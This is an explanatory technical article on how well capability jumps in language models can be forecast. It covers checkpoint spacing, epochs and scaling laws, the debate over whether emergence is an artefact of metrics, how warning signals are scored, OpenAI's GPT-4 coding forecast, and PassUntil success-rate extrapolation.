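# How far ahead emergent abilities in AI models can be predicted

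## What a capability jump is and how forecasts of one are scored

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, that learns to predict text. As developers train a model for longer or build a larger one, average prediction error falls along a smooth curve. Individual abilities often do not follow that curve. Successively larger models may do no better than chance at three-digit addition until, at some size, they start to answer correctly. Researchers call such an ability emergent. A capability jump is this rise from about chance to clearly better performance on a task, which is abrupt relative to the training or scale that precedes it.

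Much of the interest in predicting these jumps comes from concerns about safety. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of models that suddenly become able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities at a certain scale, which would be harder to handle than a more predictable improvement. A forecast helps only if it comes well before the jump, and researchers measure this lead time in several units that are hard to convert into one another.

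### Steps, epochs and checkpoints

Before training, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training then proceeds in steps. In each one, the model takes in a batch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The loss is the average penalty for these predictions, where each penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. An algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An epoch is one full pass through the training data, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns from general text.

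In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained 16 models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters for research on this process. Each batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so one step covers 2,097,152 tokens and a full run of about 300 billion tokens takes 143,000 steps. They saved each model before the first step, at ten early steps that double from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps, for a total of 154 checkpoints per model.

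The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can date a jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), which uses Pythia models, places the jump halfway between the first checkpoint that shows the ability and the one before it. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, that date can be off by 500 steps either way. Experiments on small models can use more closely spaced checkpoints. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) uses 206 to 256 checkpoints per run, and *ILDR* (2026), a study of early detection, takes measurements every 100 steps. If a warning comes less than one checkpoint interval before a jump, it can't be distinguished from no warning.

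### Smooth loss and abrupt accuracy

Pretraining loss is the part of a model's behaviour that researchers predict best. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or sometimes task performance, to model size, data or compute. A common version, known as the Chinchilla law, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from finished runs. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the usual procedure: fit the formula to many small, cheap runs, then read off the loss of a much larger run before paying for it. The trend holds over a very wide range. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, extended an earlier curve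 of loss against compute by two orders of magnitude and saw only small deviations from it.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays "near-random until a certain critical threshold of scale is reached" and then climbs well above chance. Their best-known example is a set of arithmetic problems that includes three-digit addition and subtraction. The accuracy of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2·10^22 floating-point operations (FLOPs, the basic calculations used to measure compute), which corresponds to the 13-billion-parameter model. Google's LaMDA models didn't make the same jump until about 10^23 FLOPs and 68 billion parameters, so the threshold depends on the model family as well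 as the task.

Loss and accuracy can behave so differently for two reasons. First, averaging the loss over all tokens dilutes improvements in rare skills. Suppose that one token in 100,000 requires a certain skill, and that learning the skill cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The average loss then falls by 0.00004, far too little to see on a training curve. Second, accuracy usually gives no partial credit. The probability of the right answer can rise from 1% to 20% without changing the score, as long as some wrong answer remains more probable. Wei and colleagues checked this on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, and found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose accuracy had not moved. Some researchers infer that the jumps are largely products of the scoring rule. But Wei and colleagues acknowledge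 that the improving loss did not let them predict the scale at which accuracy would start to rise.

Their definition is still the one used most in the academic literature, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), which credits them with cataloguing 137 such abilities. The formal wording mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, as CSET points out, although the original paper plainly treats both as essential. Some complexity scientists would also require an identifiable mechanism inside the network before calling anything emergent. Unpredictability is unsuitable in a definition used to study whether prediction works, because an ability would stop being emergent once somebody forecast it. The definition of a capability jump above therefore includes abruptness and leaves predictability open.

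### Three kinds of jump

A jump *across model sizes* is a gap between separate, finished models, so how abrupt it looks depends on which sizes the developers chose to train. Wei and colleagues list four- and five-digit addition as an ability that GPT-3 acquired at 175 billion parameters, but the next smaller model had 13 billion and used about a thirteenth of the compute, so performance could have risen fairly gradually between those sizes. Flat performance up to a given size is also weak evidence about larger models. GPT-3 failed to beat chance even at its largest size on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, when it was given a single worked example. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 2.5·10^24 FLOPs, about eight times the compute, without the design changes they had proposed.

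A jump *within one training run* happens to a single model as its parameters change, and an observer with enough checkpoints can date it. The timing varies by chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* compares ten Pythia runs at each model size, differing only in their seed (the random starting point), and reports that the same ability can appear at quite different points in training, though it appears earlier on average in larger models. A forecast has to account for this variation if it is for one particular run rather than the average run.

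The jump the public notices is the one between released model generations. Size, data, training methods and the later stages of training may all change together between generations, and outsiders may not know by how much. Some of the gain may not come from training. CSET notes that prompting a model to reason step by step can make it much better at mathematics with no further change to its parameters. A scaling law fitted to one family of models has no term for such an improvement.

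Pretraining loss can put the first two kinds on one axis. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that abilities appear once pretraining loss drops below a tipping point, and that the tipping point remains when continuous measures replace accuracy. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a redefinition based on loss, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Under this view, a small model late in training and a large model early in training may be equally close to a jump. Forecasting a jump would then require predicting the loss and knowing the tipping point. Scaling laws predict loss well, but finding the tipping point usually requires a model that has already crossed it. Berti and colleagues add that the link between loss and ability can break when the test differs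 from the training data.

### What "more than one epoch ahead" means

A lead in epochs equals the lead in steps times the batch size, divided by the size of the data set. The result depends almost entirely on the kind of experiment.

Many studies of abrupt learning train small networks on a few hundred or a few thousand arithmetic problems, often with the whole data set in one batch, so that every step is an epoch. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses this setup to study grokking, a delayed jump in which a network memorises its training examples long before it can answer new ones. In the run the paper plots, a small network fits its training data before step 300 but masters unseen problems only at about step 7,000. The method uses the first 400 steps to predict whether a network will generalise by step 10,000. In the plotted run, a correct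 prediction at step 400 would come about 6,600 epochs before the jump, but it would not predict when the jump would happen.

Leads of thousands of epochs are therefore unremarkable in this setting. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) classifies a run as grokking only if success on new problems trails success on the training problems by at least 500 epochs, and *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) defines the length of the delay in epochs. The studies that plot their warnings against epochs also come from this setting. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026), for example, plots an early signal of grokking this way for a run of 210,000 full-batch steps on 703 addition problems.

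With smaller batches, an epoch takes more than one step. In *Predator-Prey Model* (2025), another grokking study, an epoch of modular division takes 9 steps, so the network generalises after roughly 4,000 epochs, or about 36,000 steps. *ILDR* draws each batch at random with replacement, so training never makes a clean pass through the data. After as many draws as there are examples, about 37% of the examples have not been drawn.

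Large language models are at the opposite extreme, because they are trained on most of their text about once. The main pretraining stage of the 7-billion-parameter model in the open *Olmo 3* (2025) family covers 5.93 trillion tokens, which its developers set to be exactly one epoch. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists the last checkpoint of this stage as step 1,413,814. The Pythia models trained on the full Pile, a public text collection, stopped before completing one pass. The versions trained on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates went through it about one and a half times. The number of epochs can also differ between datasets within a single run. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which included 3.4 passes through Wikipedia and 0.44 of a pass through its filtered web text.

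The table converts the same lead of 1,000 steps in each setting.

| Setting | Steps in one epoch | 1,000 steps in epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, all data in every batch | 1 | 1,000 |
| Modular division in *Predator-Prey Model* | 9 | about 111 |
| Pythia, Pile without near-duplicates | about 98,700 | about 0.01 |
| Pythia, full Pile | about 159,300 (longer than the run) | about 0.006 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | about 1,414,000 (the whole stage) | about 0.0007 |
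| Fresh data generated during training | no epochs | undefined |

A single-pass run is too short for anyone to warn of a jump more than one epoch ahead from within the run. The Pythia runs of one and a half epochs are barely long enough, because the warning would have to come in the first 44,000 steps and the jump in the last 44,000. For large models, the nearest equivalent is a forecast made from smaller or earlier models before the run begins. When a program generates new examples during training, there is no fixed data set and therefore no epoch, so the question has to be asked in different terms.

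This may change slightly as new text runs short. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) reports that pretraining increasingly repeats data, and that a second epoch is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times the same amount of new text. Later epochs are worth less. On a fixed body of text, the number of epochs that gave the lowest loss fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. Language models may therefore come to train for several epochs, which would make a lead of two or three epochs possible, but these results don't suggest the thousands of epochs typical of grokking experiments. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) draws the same contrast between multi-epoch experiments and near single-pass pretraining, and adds that in a language model the delayed jump happens at different times for different groups of data. Repetition also makes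 scaling laws harder to use for forecasting. Classical scaling laws assume a single pass, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that their usual form, with separate terms for model size and data, fits poorly once models reuse their data.

Most forecasting studies use one of three units instead of epochs. Steps are the natural unit within a run. A share of the run makes fast and slow runs comparable. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports a warning with 52.9% of the time to the jump remaining at the fastest learning rate (the size of each parameter update) and 97.4% at the slowest. In steps, the difference is far larger, with roughly 900 remaining at the fastest rate and 112,000 at the slowest. Readers need to know the denominator of the share, because some studies divide by the time to the jump and others could divide by the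 planned length of training, which gives a smaller figure for the same warning.

For forecasts across model sizes, the natural measure of how far ahead they reach is the compute horizon, which is the compute at the predicted point divided by the compute of the largest model used to make the prediction. A forecast of the GPT-3 arithmetic jump at 2·10^22 FLOPs, from models that used at most 10^21, would have a compute horizon of 20. For forecasts across released model generations, forecasters may only be able to measure the distance in calendar time.

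### Measures of accuracy

Some forecasts give a number, such as a benchmark score or the training step at which an ability will appear. Absolute error is the distance between that number and the outcome, and researchers usually average it over many forecasts. Root-mean-square error squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives large misses more weight. If four of five predicted test scores are off by 2 points and the fifth is off by 22, the mean absolute error is 6 points and the root-mean-square error is 10. Root-mean-square error is often more informative for forecasts of jumps, because the one large miss may be the jump. When the predicted quantity is compute, it makes more sense to express errors as factors. A forecast of 10^22 FLOPs for a jump that occurs at 2·10^22 is off by a factor of two.

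A formula's error on the runs used to fit it can be smaller than its error on new runs. Chai and Xiong fitted 175 runs with a root-mean-square error of 3% in loss when they gave repetition its own term, compared with 13% for a law that treats repeated text as a smaller amount of fresh text. These figures measure how well the two formulas describe existing data, and both could have larger errors on a run ten times larger.

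Other forecasts are alarms, issued when a signal monitored during training indicates that a jump is coming. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) defines the terms needed to score them. The event is the first moment at which performance crosses a fixed level. Lead time is the training step of the event minus the training step of the alarm. The hit rate is the share of runs with a jump in which the alarm came first, and a run that jumps without an alarm is a miss. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative runs, in which the ability never appears, that set off an alarm.

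Each of these choices can make a result look better than it is. Studies differ in the accuracy level they count as the jump. *ILDR* uses 95% on unseen examples, and others use 98% or 99%. A higher level dates the jump later and lengthens every lead, even though part of the extra time is the jump itself. Howe warns against defining the level as a fraction of a run's own best score, after one late outlier in a Pythia run silently broke such a rule.

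Negative runs, in which the ability doesn't jump, are scarcer and harder to interpret. Some would have jumped with a longer budget, so an alarm in one of those is arguably correct. Others have settled into a wrong solution. In a third kind, researchers prevent the ability from forming, for example by removing the training data that would teach it. Howe requires at least five negatives in every comparison and selects thresholds under a 5% cap on false alarms. With only five negatives, a method that raises no false alarms could still have an actual false-alarm rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

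Improving one of hit rate, false alarms and lead time can also worsen the others. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tested one warning signal on 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not. With a sensitive threshold, the alarm preceded all 5 jumps by a median of 1,774 steps, but it also went off in 11 of the 12 other runs. A stricter rule caught 4 of the 5 jumps with a median lead of 1,068 steps and 6 false alarms. A very strict threshold caught only 2, with 3 false alarms. The 1,774-step lead is misleading by itself because that alarm went off in 16 of the 17 runs. The 1,068-step lead is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426 steps, and it leaves out the jump that the method missed. On another set of seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms and caught none of the jumps.

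Rank correlation measures how well a method predicts the order of runs or tasks. It is 1 when the predicted order matches the real one exactly, 0 when the two are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. It suits the study of seeds, where the aim is to predict which runs will jump early and which late, but it doesn't measure how far ahead of the jump the prediction comes. Howe compared two alarms on 30 small language models that differed only in their seed. One alarm tracked an internal component that forms before the ability does, and the other went off when the training loss fell below a chosen value. Both had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the real time of the jump. The first had a median lead of 975 steps. The second was registering the jump as it happened, with a median lead of 50 steps, and in at least one run it went off 25 steps after the jump. An alarm that always went off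 at the exact moment of the jump would have a perfect rank correlation but give no warning. Howe had registered rank correlation as the only measure before the experiment, and afterwards called that choice wrong.

Correlations that pool very different runs are also suspect. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* reports that changing the learning rate alone moves the jump from about step 1,700 to about step 115,000. Almost everything happens later in a slow run, so nearly any internal event will correlate with the jump across such a range. Lead time is also misleading on its own, because an alarm at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead but carries no information, a flaw that only the false-alarm rate reveals.

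For forecasts that give a range, coverage is the share of predicted intervals that contain the actual time of the jump. It should be near 90% for 90% intervals. Reports of coverage should also give the intervals' width and the number of trials. Width matters because an interval from the first step to the last always contains a jump that occurs during the run. The number of trials matters because nine hits out of ten are statistically compatible with a true coverage anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

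### A worked example

In a made-up example, a laboratory monitors 100 abilities that its current model lacks, and 10 of them will jump during the next training run. Its forecasting method predicts jumps in 8 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 90.

The hit rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and the false-alarm rate is 18 out of 90, or 20%. Even with these rates, only 8 of the laboratory's 26 flags are right, or 31%. The false-alarm rate is a share of the abilities that stay flat, but the laboratory cares about the share of its flags that are wrong, which is 69%. The flags are still informative, since a flagged ability has a 31% chance of jumping, compared with 10% for an ability picked at random. Of the 74 abilities without a flag, 2 will jump, or just under 3%.

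Accuracy alone would hide all of this. The method classifies 80 of the 100 abilities correctly (8 hits and 72 correctly left unflagged). A method that never flags anything would be useless, but it would classify 90 correctly.

The 31% also depends on how common jumps are. If only 2 of the 100 abilities were going to jump, the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would produce on average 1.6 correct flags and 19.6 wrong ones, so fewer than 8% of the flags would be correct. If 50 were going to jump, 80% would be correct. Late flags reduce the share that are useful. If 3 of the 8 correct flags in the original case were raised only after the jump had begun, the laboratory would have useful warning of 5 jumps out of 10, from 26 flags.

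## Smoother metrics for arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and code generation

Wei and colleagues found that small models can assign rising probability to correct answers while their accuracy stays flat. This suggests that researchers could forecast capability jumps by measuring a smoother stand-in for accuracy, called a proxy metric, on small models, then fitting a curve to it and extending the curve to larger models. Researchers have tried versions of this approach on arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and programming problems, and it has worked best on programming.

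### How all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many reported jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. They start from a simple scaling law in which the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

loss = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, the probability that the model gives to the correct token is

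p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer is L tokens long and that the test gives credit only if every token is right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

The table works this out for an answer of 10 tokens.

| Probability that each token is right | Accuracy on the whole answer | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
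| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising p from 50% to 80% adds 11 percentage points of accuracy. Raising it from 80% to 95% is half as large an increase but adds 49 points. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would see almost no change and then a steep climb. The expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls in direct proportion to the error rate per token, so it shows no such sudden change. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo measure it with token edit distance, which counts the additions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one.

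The independence assumption is false, as they acknowledge. A model that mishandles a carry in an addition problem, for example, may get several digits wrong at once. When mistakes cluster like this, accuracy is higher than p^L and rises less steeply. In the extreme case, where the tokens of an answer are either all right or all wrong, accuracy equals p. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining the general shape of a jump than for predicting where one will occur.

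A smooth improvement can also look abrupt if the larger models are far apart in size, as in the GPT-3 family, or if the test has too few questions to distinguish the low accuracy of small models from zero.

### The tests on GPT-3 and BIG-Bench

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the argument on the four GPT-3 models then publicly available from OpenAI (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters). The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy showed the familiar jump. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance instead, performance improved steadily with model size.

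They also kept accuracy as the metric and generated many more test questions. With the larger test, even the smallest model scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as p^L predicts. This is stronger evidence than the change of metric, because it shows that small models already had some of the ability by the original standard. However, the researchers studied models that had already been trained, and didn't hold back the largest one to predict its score from the other three. With only four points, and a 26-fold gap in size between the last two, a line can look smooth even if the underlying trend is quite irregular.

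For other model families, they used published results from BIG-Bench. They calculated an "emergence score" by dividing the total range of a model family's performance by the typical change from one model size to the next, so a curve with one unusually large step scores high. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. In Jason Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under two metrics. One was exact string match, which requires the whole output to be correct. The other was multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise.

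The 92% figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use these two metrics, since common metrics will account for more reported jumps of any kind. The researchers avoided this problem with a direct test on Google's LaMDA models. They took tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth. If a question has two options and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.4, the error is (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. This error shrinks gradually as the probability rises, whereas multiple-choice grade changes only when the probability passes 0.5.

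The researchers also produced sudden jumps by changing the metric. Small networks trained to compress and reconstruct images improved smoothly with size when the researchers measured average error. When they instead counted the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed the same pattern when a set of several characters earned credit only if every one was classified correctly.

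The preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* called metric choice "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but the final version calls it "possibly responsible for some". The final version also allows that some abilities may appear abruptly for other reasons, such as a genuine break in the scaling law.

Later work supports the weaker claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that metric choice accounts for some reported jumps but that others also appear in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gives an example from pretraining. On its main set of tests, models switch abruptly between modes of behaviour, and the switches remain when the researchers replace accuracy with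 the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. Performance on ten common datasets was stable over the same period, so general measurement noise is an unlikely cause. The loss thresholds described earlier also persist under continuous measures.

### Why multiple-choice scores are harder to predict

The formula p^L is of little use for multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to rank a few options. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how such a test turns a predictable quantity into an unpredictable one. They tested models and checkpoints from five families on 12 well-known benchmarks. For each question, at every stage of the scoring, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with training compute across the models of a family.

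Scoring begins with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written next. On ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, this score had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Converting the logarithm into an ordinary probability doesn't change the order of the models, so rank correlations stay the same.

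The correlation drops sharply at the next stage, when the scoring program discards everything except the listed options and divides the probability of the correct option by the total for all of them. The score then depends on the wrong options as well, and the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 falls to about 40%. Converting this relative probability into a Brier score changes little, but converting it into accuracy, which records only whether the correct option was rated most probable, weakens the correlation further.

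Suppose that a question has two options, and a small model gives the correct one a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01, with the rest going to text that isn't one of the options. The relative probability of the correct option is 67%, so the model gets the question right. A larger model doubles the probability of the correct option to 0.04 but gives the wrong one 0.05. The relative probability of the correct option falls to 44%, so the larger model gets the question wrong. Even a perfect forecast of the correct option's probability would not have been enough to predict this.

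The same problem arises when the correct option has a fairly high probability. In an example from the study, a model gives that option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If most of the 0.6 is on a single wrong option, the model answers incorrectly.

ARC Challenge was typical of the 12 benchmarks. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues compared the stages across all combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, and the correlations weakened in the expected order in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the type of correlation. They also explain why averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem. Random measurement errors tend to cancel. But a shift of probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct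 answer, so there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel.

The Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps in the earlier result, but here it correlated with compute only somewhat better than accuracy did, and much less well than the original log-probability did. A metric can therefore make a curve smoother without making it much easier to predict.

To forecast accuracy properly, researchers would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. This may be possible because the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as compute grows. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varies by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues leave open whether anyone can extrapolate these trends. They measured correlations among existing models and made no forecasts, so they identified the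 source of the difficulty but not the size of the forecast errors it would cause.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

Programming problems avoid the trouble that wrong options cause in multiple-choice questions. A model writes a program that either passes a set of automatic checks or fails, and random guesses almost never pass. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes an early forecast of a frontier model's performance on such problems.

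OpenAI used HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems in the Python programming language. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI assumed that its logarithm, averaged over a group of problems, follows a power law in training compute C:

−average of log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. It fitted the formula to models that had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, which gives a compute horizon of at least 1,000. It registered the predictions before training ended and used only information available before training began. This is a much stricter test than fitting a curve to finished models, because nobody could adjust the method to suit the result.

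OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups according to how well smaller models did on them. It published a plot for the third-easiest group, in which GPT-4's result is very close to the predicted curve. OpenAI says the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The report doesn't quantify the prediction errors.

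The grouping matters because the average logarithm of the pass rates doesn't determine the average pass rate. If a model passes two problems 10% of the time each, its average pass rate is 10%. If it passes one problem 1% of the time and the other always, the average logarithm is the same, but the average pass rate is 50.5%. Within a group of similarly difficult problems, the average logarithm gives a better estimate of the average pass rate.

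Excluding the hardest problems matters more for forecasting jumps. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI had to restrict the formula to problems that every model used in the fit solved at least once in many attempts. The forecast therefore doesn't cover problems that small models never solved, where a larger model's performance could be most surprising.

### PassUntil

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) set out to test this kind of prediction publicly, since OpenAI had disclosed little about its method. They suspected that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because ordinary tests can't detect very low success rates.

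If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving each of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval and attempts each one once, the probability that it solves none is 0.999^164, or 85%. A model with a 0.01% chance would score zero 98% of the time. The two models would usually get the same score, even though one is ten times as likely to solve each problem.

Their method, PassUntil, replaces the fixed number of attempts with a fixed number of successes. The model answers a question, a program checks the answer, and the process repeats until r answers have passed, where r is usually 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Two successes in 2,000 attempts, for instance, give an estimate of 0.1%. Easy questions finish quickly, so most of the computation goes to hard ones. The process stops after at most 10,000 attempts per question on HumanEval and 100,000 on other tasks.

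The estimate is the rate that makes the observed number of attempts most likely, but it is imprecise when r is small. With r = 1 and a true rate of 0.1%, an early success produces a very high estimate, and such cases raise the average estimate to about 0.7%. With r = 2, the average is about 0.2%. Estimates of very low rates indicate the order of magnitude better than the exact value.

Hu and colleagues then derive a scaling law for the success rate. They assume that the loss on each token of the correct answer falls towards zero as a power of model size, with the same exponent for every token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives

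success rate = exp(−c · N^(−α))

where c and α are now positive constants. This has the same form as p^L in the argument about arithmetic. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line:

log(−log(success rate)) = log c − α · log N

This makes extrapolation simple. If α is 0.3, a tenfold increase in parameters halves the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is the same as taking the square root of the success rate. If a model succeeds 0.1% of the time, models 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger would succeed about 3%, 18% and 42% of the time. With one attempt at each of HumanEval's 164 problems, the four models would solve about 0, 5, 29 and 69. The scores seem to jump from nothing, but the transformed values lie on a straight line that begins well before the jump.

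### The forecast for the 2.4-billion-parameter model

To test the law, Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with about 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code alone and the other on a mixture of code and ordinary text. They fitted the law to the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the performance of the largest.

They did this in two ways. The simpler way was to average the success rate over all questions and fit a single line. This can mislead when questions differ in difficulty. On one easy HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a harder problem, the three smallest models never succeeded and the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached only 0.8%. The easy problem dominates changes in the average until progress on it levels off, and the hard one contributes later.

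The more elaborate method therefore fits a separate curve to each question and averages the predictions. For questions with too few successes, it predicts the larger model's loss on a known correct answer, then converts that loss into a success rate using the relationship between the two estimated from easier questions. The table compares both methods with the measured results, with relative errors in brackets.

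| Task and training data | Measured success rate | One curve for all questions | One curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% (9%) | 5.987% (0.05%) |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% (21%) | 4.402% (3%) |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% (9%) | 0.352% (1.7%) |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% (9%) | 0.311% (19%) |

Date Understanding consists of questions about calendar dates, and in Emoji Movie the model has to identify films from emoji. The best-known figure, a deviation of 0.05%, is the smallest of these eight errors. Such a close match must be partly luck, since the same method was off by 3% on the same problems in the other series and by 19% on Emoji Movie. Errors of a few per cent to 20% would still be very good for a forecast of a jump.

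But the forecasts didn't extend far beyond the models used in the fit. The 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.5 times as much compute as the largest of those models, whereas OpenAI's forecast covered at least a 1,000-fold increase. The predicted success rates were also low. With one attempt at each of the 41 Emoji Movie questions in the test, a model with a success rate of 0.26% would score zero about 90% of the time. The experiment shows that performance can improve in a regular way while an ordinary test shows no improvement, but not that the same trend continues through a large jump.

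PassUntil also needs tasks on which a random guess is almost always wrong. On a question with four options, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, which hides the small improvements the method is meant to detect. Free-text answers can also be right by chance. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of the original 50 Emoji Movie questions because the film titles were common words, which small models sometimes produced by accident.

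### Tasks that improve faster than the law predicts

Some tasks didn't follow the straight line. Hu and colleagues examined eight BIG-Bench tasks that ask a model to continue unusual patterns, such as dates rewritten in an odd format. On five, the transformed curve bent, with performance improving faster and faster as model size increased, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the curve's shape.

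Acceleration is a serious problem for forecasting, because a straight line fitted to small models' results will underestimate how well large models perform. Finer measurement doesn't help, since these curves were already smooth and the success rate itself accelerates.

A common explanation of jumps is that a task requires several steps, all of which must be right. Hu and colleagues prove that this can't produce acceleration as they define it. If each step follows the scaling law at its own speed, the easy steps soon cause few failures and the overall result depends mostly on the slowest-improving step, so the combined curve becomes less steep. All-or-nothing scoring can make plain accuracy look abrupt, but it can't explain why the transformed curve steepens.

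They suggest instead that a model may contain several internal mechanisms, or circuits, that can each solve the task. A circuit that works well in small models but improves slowly can hide another that starts worse and improves faster. When the second overtakes the first, progress speeds up. A curve based on two circuits fit the data better than a straight line, but this is weak evidence because the curve has four adjustable constants instead of two and was fitted to at most seven model sizes. The researchers call their own validation superficial. If they are right, a small model's success rate may mostly reflect a mechanism that the large model no longer relies on.

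### How far the success-rate curves extend

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested longer extrapolations with the Pythia models. They measured success rates on 128 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 128 competition problems from another benchmark. They then held out the result for the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model and fitted a curve to models and checkpoints trained with less compute. They repeated this with different limits on how much compute the models in the fit could have used.

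On GSM8K, a formula based on compute predicted performance reliably when the largest model used to fit it had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. With one attempt per problem, the relative error in the negative logarithm of the success rate was then about 10%. If the true success rate were 5%, an error of that size would give a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%. When only models below that compute threshold were available, the error grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

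So the reliable compute horizon was about 100, far longer than in the PassUntil experiment but shorter than the one OpenAI reports for GPT-4. OpenAI trained its small models specifically for the forecast and excluded the hardest problems, so the two figures don't conflict. The Pythia result is also a backtest, in which the researchers knew the answer when they designed the formula.

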